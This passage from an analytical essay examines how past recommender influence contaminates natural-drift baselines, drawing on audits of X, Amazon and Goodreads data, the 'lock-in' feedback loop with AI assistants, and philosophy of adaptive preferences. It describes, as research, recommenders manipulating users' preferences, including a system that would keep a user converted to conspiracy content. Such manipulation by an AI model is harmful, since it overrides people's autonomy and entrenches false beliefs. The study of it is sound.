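Removing personalization also changes the mix of content. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compared the chronological and algorithmic feeds of the same US Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers matched 188 left-leaning users with 188 right-leaning ones. The chronological feeds showed them posts from about 22,900 accounts, while the algorithmic feeds showed posts from about 11,800. Posts from Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in 94 users' chronological feeds and 179 users' algorithmic feeds.

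The chronological feeds were more varied in this sense, but they divided users more clearly by party. Two people who saw posts from the same account were more likely to share a political leaning when the feed was chronological. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), the study that originally collected the feeds, also found that news outlets were much more dominant in chronological timelines.

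A drift penalty that used this feed as its baseline would treat the partisan division as natural. Some of that division comes from whom people chose to follow on their own, but some may come from accounts that Twitter suggested. Comparing the two feeds on one day can't separate these causes, because the user already has a follow list in both cases.

### New and automated accounts

A new account has no history on the platform, so the recommender can't have shaped its first feed through earlier recommendations to that user. But the person who opened it has probably used other recommenders, and someone who first joins X in 2026, twenty years after Twitter launched, may well differ from people who joined earlier.

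Automated test accounts, often called sock puppets, avoid this problem because they have no human user with past exposure to recommendations. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 new accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. The language model GPT-4o controlled each account according to one of 14 written personas, which specified characteristics such as age, education and political views.

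Each agent began by choosing accounts to follow from X's own suggestions. It then browsed for about ten minutes eight times a day, four times on the algorithmic feed and four on the chronological one. For every post, it decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The instructions encouraged at least one action for every five posts, so that X's algorithm would have data to learn from.

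Morosini and colleagues calculate amplification differently from Huszár and colleagues, by comparing the share of posts of a given kind in an account's two feeds. The last three columns of the table show how much higher or lower that share was in the algorithmic feed.

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | All accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
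| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

Right-leaning posts became more common in the algorithmic feed whatever the persona's politics. The change in left-leaning posts was statistically significant only for right-leaning personas, who saw fewer of them. The rise in toxic posts was concentrated among left-leaning personas. Across all personas, toxic posts rose by 39.2% in relative terms, from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%.

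The chronological feeds of these new accounts already contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones. That could reflect who was posting after the election, the personas' own choices, or the accounts X suggested. If X's suggestions contributed, surroundings error was present from the first day, even though the accounts had no history.

A new account's algorithmic feed also depends on X's data from other users. Efstratiou and colleagues describe this as a common criticism of automated audits, since an apparent algorithmic preference may be an aggregate of earlier users' preferences. The objection is more serious for a natural-drift baseline, because earlier recommendations may have shaped those preferences.

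Researchers can separate some of these influences by running accounts in pairs. Efstratiou and colleagues describe a YouTube study in which one account imitated a real user and another followed recommendations at random, which let the researchers estimate what the algorithm added to the user's own choices. They also describe a Twitter study in which some accounts used the "Who to follow" list to build their networks and others ignored it. The accounts that ignored it ended up with more homogeneous networks, so avoiding recommendations doesn't necessarily produce a more varied feed.

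### Exposure without human change

Morosini and colleagues kept each agent's persona and instructions the same throughout their audit while changing the age, gender or location that X could see. None of these changes had a significant average effect after correction for the number of tests, but the effects differed between personas. Of 252 separate estimates, 26 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The feed that X gives one kind of new user may therefore be a poor guide to the feed it gives another.

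The same fixed persona means the audit can't measure preference change. If an agent with the woodworker's 2021 tastes watched commentary for five years, its instructions would still describe someone with those tastes. In the commentary example, the audit can measure $s$, the content the platform shows, but not the number 0.2, which determines how strongly that content changes a person.

A designer could let the agent's persona change in response to what it was shown, but would have to write a rule for those changes or rely on the language model to predict how people change. The resulting baseline would be a simulation with real posts, and the designer would need to check its predictions about human tastes against data from people.

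Audits also go out of date quickly. In a footnote to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), Li and Gao report that X updated its prediction model in January 2026, and that the ranking weights X published in August 2026 cut the weight on predicted replies from 13.5 to 5.0. The 2024 audit therefore describes an earlier version of X's feed. It is still useful for interpreting records from 2024, because it helps an analyst estimate what users saw at that time.

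### Records from before a recommender

Sufficiently old records contain choices that real people made before the recommender influenced them. Amazon's book ratings seem like a good source because they go back to 1998. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, used about 51 million of these ratings, from 1998 to 2018, to test whether it had become harder for readers to change their preferences.

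His measure, Barrier-to-Exit, gives each user a score for each category of book, such as thrillers. The score is the sum of the stars the user gave in a period, weighted by how well each book fits the category. Scores within two standard deviations of the user's recent average count as usual behaviour. When a user's score rises above that range and later falls below it, the measure counts this as a change of preference and adds up all the scores in between. Scores of 4, 5 and 3 would give a barrier of 12. A higher total is meant to indicate that the user had to do more to show that their preferences had changed.

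After adjusting for how many ratings users gave, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or about 43% over twenty years. He concludes that changing preferences had become harder for the users he analysed, but says the study does not provide a "smoking gun" for manipulation.

One reason is that the sample includes only the roughly 51,000 users, out of about 15 million, who rated enough books and changed their preferences in the required way. It would therefore leave out any readers whose tastes the recommender had held completely fixed, although they would be the strongest evidence of its influence.

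The trend also has other possible causes. Amazon's catalogue grew enormously, and its customers in 2018 were a different mix of people from those in 1998. Rating habits may have changed too. If everyone began giving the same books 10% more stars, every score and threshold would rise by 10%, and so would the barrier, even though readers were changing their preferences exactly as before. Adjusting for the number of ratings would not remove this increase.

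With only one trend, an analyst can't divide the 1.8% among these causes. The recommender could have caused all of it or none of it. The recommender could even have lowered the barrier while other changes raised it by more.

Amazon's data also lack a clear period before the recommender system. According to Rystrøm, the ratings begin in 1998, the same year Amazon introduced collaborative filtering, which recommends items based on patterns in many customers' behaviour. The early years contain very few observations.

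### Goodreads before and after 2011

The book site Goodreads offers a better comparison. For its first several years, users could recommend books only to one another. In 2011, the site introduced algorithmic recommendations for people who had rated at least 20 books. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand, 2025) looks for changes around that date in public records of about 876,000 users from 2007 to 2017.

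Vaez Barenji and colleagues found no clear effect of algorithmic recommendations on what Goodreads users read. The variety of genres that people read in a month rose at first, held fairly steady until about 2012 and then declined. Recommendations might have narrowed people's choices, but the change was gradual, and the catalogue grew and the users changed over the same years. The researchers also point out that algorithmic recommendations are less prominent on Goodreads than on many other platforms, so a small effect there would not be surprising.

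The records include only public profiles that were still active in 2017 or 2018, so a baseline fitted to them would leave out people who had left. Some of the dates when users first interacted with a book were wrong, so the researchers used the date of the last recorded interaction. A book that someone added in 2009 and rated in 2013 would therefore count as activity from 2013, after the recommender had arrived.

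The early users had also been exposed to other recommenders, since Amazon had been recommending books for about nine years by 2007. The Goodreads records can therefore show what happened before Goodreads had its own algorithm, but not what readers would have chosen if they had never seen a recommender.

### Why a pre-system baseline ages

Even a record of behavior unaffected by recommenders has to be projected forward, and the result depends on the projection method. For example, among books whose author's gender was known, the share by women in Goodreads users' activity rose from about 30% in the early years to just over 50% by 2011, then stayed fairly stable until 2017. Almost all of the change came before Goodreads introduced its recommender.

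An analyst could draw three different baselines from the same years without a recommender. Using the 2007 level, the analyst would conclude that readers in 2017 had moved 20 percentage points away from their natural course. Using the 2011 level would give almost no departure. Extending the earlier rise of about five points a year would predict 80% by 2017, so the actual 50% would look as though the recommender had held women authors back by 30 points.

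The further a baseline extends, the more it depends on such a choice. After fifteen years, the people in the records have grown older, new kinds of books have appeared, and public events have changed what interests people. Many current users also have no early record. Someone who is 20 in 2026 was about five when Goodreads introduced its algorithm, so their baseline would have to come from another generation.

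Comparing platforms would help more than extending one platform's trend. If several similar platforms introduced recommenders in different years, an analyst could check whether readers' tastes changed after each introduction while remaining steady on platforms that did not yet have one. This would separate the recommender's effect from that of a cultural trend that affected all the platforms equally. The comparison would still fail if companies introduced recommenders because their users or catalogues were already changing, or if many people used more than one platform.

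### AI assistants and later human data

AI assistants such as ChatGPT create a similar problem. People read an assistant's answers, then write text and give feedback that may help train the next version. A developer who treats this data as an independent record of human views may be counting the earlier version's influence as part of those views.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop could make people's beliefs less diverse and entrench false ones. In their mathematical model, many people and one AI system try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and consults the AI, which bases its answer on what everyone believes. People treat that answer as independent evidence although it already reflects their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

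With $N-1$ people and one AI, the outcome depends on

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2,$$

where $\lambda_1$ is how much weight the AI gives to each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ is how much weight each person gives to the AI's. The product is the factor by which repeated evidence grows or shrinks each time it goes around the loop. If it is 0.9, the repetition fades and new observations eventually lead everyone to the right answer. If it is 1.1, the repetition grows until new observations hardly matter, and the group becomes confident in a wrong answer. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 whenever both weights are above 0.1.

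That makes lock-in look easier than it may be in practice. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual's opinion less weight as a group gets larger, so the product does not necessarily grow with the number of users. The model also leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge the AI gets independently of its users. In a simulation, 100 language-model agents debating four topics converged on extreme views, but they had been instructed to consult an authority and update their beliefs.

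Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured how varied the concepts in people's messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if training on new human data narrows people's ideas, the trend in diversity should turn downwards when a new version replaces an old one.

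Qiu and colleagues found that diversity dropped at all three version changes they could test, on their main measure. The trend over the whole period was less consistent. Value-related concepts became less diverse in conversations with GPT-4 but more diverse in those with GPT-3.5. A separate analysis of the most active users linked version changes to lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain what caused the drops.

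A new version of an assistant may change what people ask for without changing what they believe. If it is better at summarizing news but refuses more questions about religion, for example, users will bring it different topics. The conversations only record what people discussed with the assistant, so a narrower range of topics doesn't necessarily mean that users' preferences have narrowed.

### A change in vocabulary is not a change in preferences

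Other evidence comes from word choice. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reviews studies showing that words such as "delve", "underscore" and "intricate" have become much more common in scientific writing since 2022. Many of these words are also unusually frequent in AI-generated text. Some of the increase may come from text that an assistant wrote, so scientific papers alone can't show that people have changed how they express themselves.

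Speech is more informative. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examines about 1.4 million podcast episodes and reports that ChatGPT's word preferences have measurably influenced spoken language. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the study combines the usage rates of other words that followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual use of "delve" and this combined rate.

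This method, called synthetic control, builds a natural-drift baseline for a word, and that baseline can be wrong in the same way as a baseline for a user. If ChatGPT also made the comparison words more common, the baseline would rise with them and the estimate of ChatGPT's effect would be too small. If it made them less common, the estimate would be too large. The method also assumes that, without ChatGPT, the words would have kept following similar trends after 2022.

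If the estimate is right, an AI system can influence the words people say, including people who may never have used it, but the estimate doesn't show whether their preferences or values have changed. A podcast host might pick up "delve" from a colleague or a script and still want the same things as before. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* also cautions that detecting such words does not by itself show whether or how AI is changing human language.

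Measuring preferences would require an experiment. Qiu and colleagues suggest that companies with chatbots run randomized trials, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers. A company could, for example, keep a random group of users on an old version for a year, then ask users of both versions the same moral and political questions without an assistant's help. That would measure the difference between the two versions, not the effect of having an assistant. The group on the old version would also spend the year reading emails, articles and posts that other people wrote with the new one.

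## Should past influence be removed from the baseline?

Even if a company had a trustworthy record of its users' tastes from before its recommender affected them, it would have to decide whether to use that record in a drift penalty.

Suppose the recommender began showing jazz to Ruth and short comic clips to Daniel in 2021, when neither had much interest in what they were shown. By 2026, Ruth loves jazz and goes to concerts, while Daniel watches clips until two in the morning and wishes he didn't. On a scale from 0 to 1, Ruth's taste for jazz and Daniel's taste for clips both rose from 0.2 to 0.8, and neither would have changed without the recommender. A cleaned baseline, which removes the recommender's influence, would put both users at 0.2.

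### The argument for removal

The case for a cleaned baseline rests on three premises:

1. A drift penalty should count influence on users' preferences that they did not freely accept.
2. Past recommenders exerted such influence, and users' preferences still carry its effects.
3. If a baseline contains an influence, a penalty based on it cannot count a new system's continuation of that influence.

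The woodworker's example has already shown that the claim about continuation, which is the easiest to check, is nearly right. It is slightly too strong, because a baseline that starts from today's tastes and then drifts back would count part of the continued influence. The claim also applies only to the penalty. Without using a baseline, a company could ask users whether they regret the time they spent on the site and lower a policy's score when they do.

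The evidence that past recommenders influenced people is better for groups than for individuals. The experiment on X, for example, measured an average shift in opinion, and we can't tell from an average which users changed or whether they minded. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the degree of undesirable and manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

The hardest premise to apply is that a penalty should count influence users did not freely accept. Carroll and colleagues propose a penalty that counts every departure from the baseline, and they concede that it will penalize some safe policies. To exclude influence that users freely accepted, the company would have to distinguish Daniel's change from Ruth's, even though their numbers are the same.

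### When a preference's history counts against it

Philosophers have studied a similar problem through the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard for social choices when those wants may result from a process that pre-empts the choice. The fox stops wanting the grapes only because he believes he can't have them, yet by that standard, keeping them from him does him no harm. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people adjust in this way to what is possible for them.

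Elster also argues that the standard gives no guidance if preferences adapt without limit, because people would be satisfied whatever anyone did. A drift penalty with a fully contaminated baseline has much the same defect, because users' tastes would have adapted to whichever recommender the site ran first, and keeping them there would incur no penalty.

Daniel's case differs from the fox's because he could have searched for other videos at any time. Colburn's account in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) covers more than constraints. Colburn argues that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because they come from covert influence, meaning influence whose explanation the person is necessarily unaware of. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people decide to change their own preferences.

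How well this fits recommenders depends on how we read "necessarily". If influence were covert whenever users didn't know how the system was affecting them, most past influence would qualify, probably including Ruth's introduction to jazz. If it must depend on the user's ignorance, the account may leave out Daniel, who has read about how feeds hold attention and still can't put his phone down.

Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. Whether a preference is worth pursuing depends on the person's own appraisal of it. This gives plausible answers for Ruth, who is glad of the change, and Daniel, who isn't. However, an influence can change the appraisal along with the preference. Bob, from the earlier example, approves of conspiracy content once exposure to it has converted him.

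Philosophers have proposed two tests for nudges (attempts to steer people's choices) that bear on this difficulty. As Carroll and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper, Paul and Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards, a test Bob's conversion would pass. Pettigrew replies that manipulation can produce this approval, and proposes that people should agree both before and after. Bob's conversion would fail this second test because he would have refused it beforehand. Ruth's case is less clear, since in 2021 she might have had no opinion about becoming a jazz lover.

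Other philosophers consider how a person's life is going as well as where the preference came from. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* contrasts Elster's complaint about autonomy with objections by Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, capability theorists who judge wellbeing by what people are able to do and be. Someone used to deprivation may feel content with it, which LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes as a widely voiced reason not to equate wellbeing with happiness. Serene Khader combines both concerns by treating a preference as adaptive when it conflicts with objective values and arose in bad circumstances. Daniel's lost sleep would matter on her account.

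The company would then need its own account of what is good for people, a need the 2022 proposals were meant to avoid. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that there may be no proper ethical ranking of people's preferences, or that it may be unethical to write one into a system. Even if a ranking exists, we may not trust designers to describe it.

Each of these tests requires information that a platform's log doesn't contain, such as what users understood, what they now approve of, or how well they sleep. Records may help a company estimate the size of past influence, but the company would have to ask users whether they accept that influence.

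### A user who could see everything

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described an ideal of natural drift that might make it unnecessary to judge influences one by one. They imagine an "omniscient" user who has direct access to all content, can process it, and fully controls how their own preferences evolve. Such a user might discover jazz and decide to pursue it, then discover comic clips and decide not to make them a habit. Comparing real users with this ideal would separate the changes users would have chosen from those they would not.

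No such person exists to supply data, so random slates stand in for the ideal. With random slates, the policy no longer chooses the content or controls what people believe is available. Someone whom a policy shows only commentary, for example, may conclude that the site has little else.

However, a random slate is a small sample. Suppose one video in 100,000 is a jazz recording and Ruth watches 20,000 random videos over five years. She has only about an 18% chance of seeing any jazz recordings, whereas the omniscient user would know about all of them. The old recommender may therefore have brought Ruth closer to the ideal than chance would have, but a penalty based on random exposure would count her love of jazz as a departure from the baseline.

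Random slates also don't give users control over how they develop. Daniel's tastes would respond to whatever appeared, and he would have no more say over the slate than before.

The ideal doesn't determine which past influence to remove, because the imagined user has to exercise control from some starting point. If Bob gains full control after his conversion, he may use it to remain a conspiracy theorist. The company would still have to choose when his control begins.

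In 2024, Carroll and colleagues discussed a related philosophical idea, the ideal observer, whom Roderick Firth described as omniscient and able to perceive everything. They doubt that anyone could become one in practice. A person who had absorbed every video on a site would also be so unlike Ruth that their tastes might be a poor guide to hers.

### Choosing which influence to subtract

One objection to removing the recommender's past influence from the baseline is that every preference has outside causes. Ruth's earlier taste for pop may have come from the radio, her sister and record companies' marketing. If the company subtracts only the recommender's influence, it makes a value judgement that the other influences are more truly Ruth's own.

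The 2024 paper supports this objection. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ mainly in which of a person's past, present, future or hypothetical preferences count. They conclude that every objective either risks undesirable influence or makes the system impractically cautious.

They also give an example in which the mathematics doesn't determine the right choice. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's example has exactly the same structure, with conspiracy content in place of the nudge. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, yet any rule that uses only these numbers has to treat them alike.

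The best reply is that leaving past influence in the baseline is a value judgement too. Suppose a company learns Bob's preferences after his conversion and trains a system to satisfy them. Carroll and colleagues show that the system's best policy is then to keep him converted, and to convert him again if he loses interest. Periodically relearning his preferences might not help, because he may ask for more of the same.

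Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule that doesn't require choosing one version of the user. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every version of the user that could come about rates it at least as highly as inaction. Only inaction meets this standard for Bob and Diana. Someone must also decide what inaction means, so the rule doesn't provide a neutral reference point either.

A company can still justify subtracting its recommender's influence on Ruth's tastes and leaving the radio's. It can accept responsibility for changes its own software caused without deciding which of her tastes are authentic. That reason doesn't show that the recommender's influence was harmful.

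### Influence that users welcome

Ruth's love of jazz is the obvious case against removing all past influence. If her baseline is 0.2, every jazz recording she picks adds 0.6 to the distance, so the penalty makes the system less likely to recommend music she loves. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating a system by natural preferences means giving up on helping people improve beyond their natural course. Removing past influence from the baseline would extend this problem to improvements that have already happened.

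The company could respond by subtracting only the influence that users disown. After asking both users, it would set Ruth's baseline at 0.8 and Daniel's at 0.2. Their answers might also reflect the recommender's influence. To check, the company could explain how each user's viewing had changed and ask again, or ask again after the user had spent a month away from the site. If Ruth still valued jazz, her approval would be less likely to be a passing effect of her feed. But these checks wouldn't detect a lasting change in her judgement, and Bob might pass them too.

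Some uncertainty of this kind may be tolerable. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

### Steering people back

Another objection is that moving users towards their estimated former tastes would itself be manipulation. The company would again be changing people by choosing what they see, possibly without telling them, and its estimate could be wrong.

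Even a correct estimate could lead to harm. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, even though he would be unhappy at every later step.

Defenders of a cleaned baseline can point out that a company can measure users against it without steering anyone, but using it in a drift penalty can create an incentive to steer. Suppose the system scores each pick by adding the user's current taste for it to their taste under the cleaned baseline, much as in the penalized objective of Carroll and colleagues. The woodworker's tastes for woodworking and commentary are now (0.6, 0.8) and were (0.96, 0.28) in 2021. With the 2021 tastes as the baseline, a woodworking video scores 0.6 + 0.96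 = 1.56, and a commentary video scores 0.8 + 0.28 = 1.08. If the system restores the user's 2021 tastes, the woodworking video scores 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.92. The system therefore scores higher by showing woodworking, and higher still by making the user like it as much as before.

The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues wouldn't reward this change, but it would still favour woodworking videos.

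The reply is more convincing when the user has asked for the change. Colburn notes that someone who fails to change their own preferences openly might decide to rely on an expert in covert persuasion. That person would knowingly choose to be persuaded, even though the expert's method would be hidden from them.

### A measurable present and an estimated past

Today's preferences also have a practical advantage, because a company can test them repeatedly. Nobody can check what Daniel would have liked in 2026 without the recommender. Daniel can also dispute a mistaken claim about his present tastes much more easily than one about the tastes he might have developed.

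This advantage matters less if today's preferences are the wrong thing to measure. If the correct baseline for Daniel is 0.2, using his current taste of 0.8 gives an error of 0.6, however precise the measurement. A reconstruction with a typical error of 0.3 would usually be closer. For a user whose taste had moved by only 0.1, today's taste would usually be the better estimate.

Reconstruction is therefore most useful when past influence was large and the estimate is fairly accurate. These conditions may rarely occur together, because long exposure can erase the evidence of users' original tastes. If the model incorrectly estimates the influence of content, the errors may also skew many users' reconstructed tastes in the same direction, and averaging over more users wouldn't remove them.

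Current-state baselines aren't fully observable either, since a company has to infer present preferences from picks and forecast any natural drift after today.

### Three uses of a cleaned baseline

How much these objections matter depends on how the company uses the cleaned baseline. The company could use it to diagnose past influence, to stop penalizing a new system for reversing that influence, or to push users towards the baseline.

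| Use | Ruth and jazz | Daniel and clips |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose past influence | Justified | Justified |
| Stop penalizing reversal | Not justified while she values jazz | Justified |
| Push the user towards the baseline | Not justified | Justified only if he asks for it |

For diagnosis, the company compares today's preferences with the cleaned baseline. In both cases it would find that the recommender had raised a taste by 0.6. The company doesn't have to judge whether the change was good, and it can report a range if it is unsure of the baseline. It may need only group averages, which experiments can estimate more reliably than one user's history.

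To stop penalizing reversal, the company could penalize only movement outside the range between the cleaned baseline and the current one. If Daniel's taste for clips fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the system could adapt without a penalty. If the system raised his taste to 0.9, the penalized distance would be 0.1. The company would not need to know exactly what Daniel's taste would have been without the old system, but the rule would also allow a new recommender to keep his taste at 0.8.

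The same rule would leave Ruth's love of jazz unprotected. If pop brought in more engagement, a new recommender could gradually reduce her interest in jazz to 0.2 without penalty. Because she values that interest, her baseline should stay at 0.8. The old system caused both changes, but that alone doesn't justify treating their reversal the same way.

Pushing Ruth towards 0.2 would take away something she values. Daniel's regret is a reason to offer him help, but he may prefer a nightly time limit to a system that tries to change his tastes. The model's estimate covers what makes him pick clips but not his wish to stop. A taste of 0.2 is therefore only an estimate of how weakly clips would have attracted him. He might want to avoid them altogether or watch them only at weekends.

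If Daniel does ask for help, the company also has to decide what to do when he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells an AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. They say it may be unclear which request the assistant should follow. Daniel might similarly ask on Monday afternoon for fewer clips, then want them back at 1 a.m. on Thursday. The site could let him choose in advance how long it waits before restoring the clips, such as a day, so that he has agreed to the delay.
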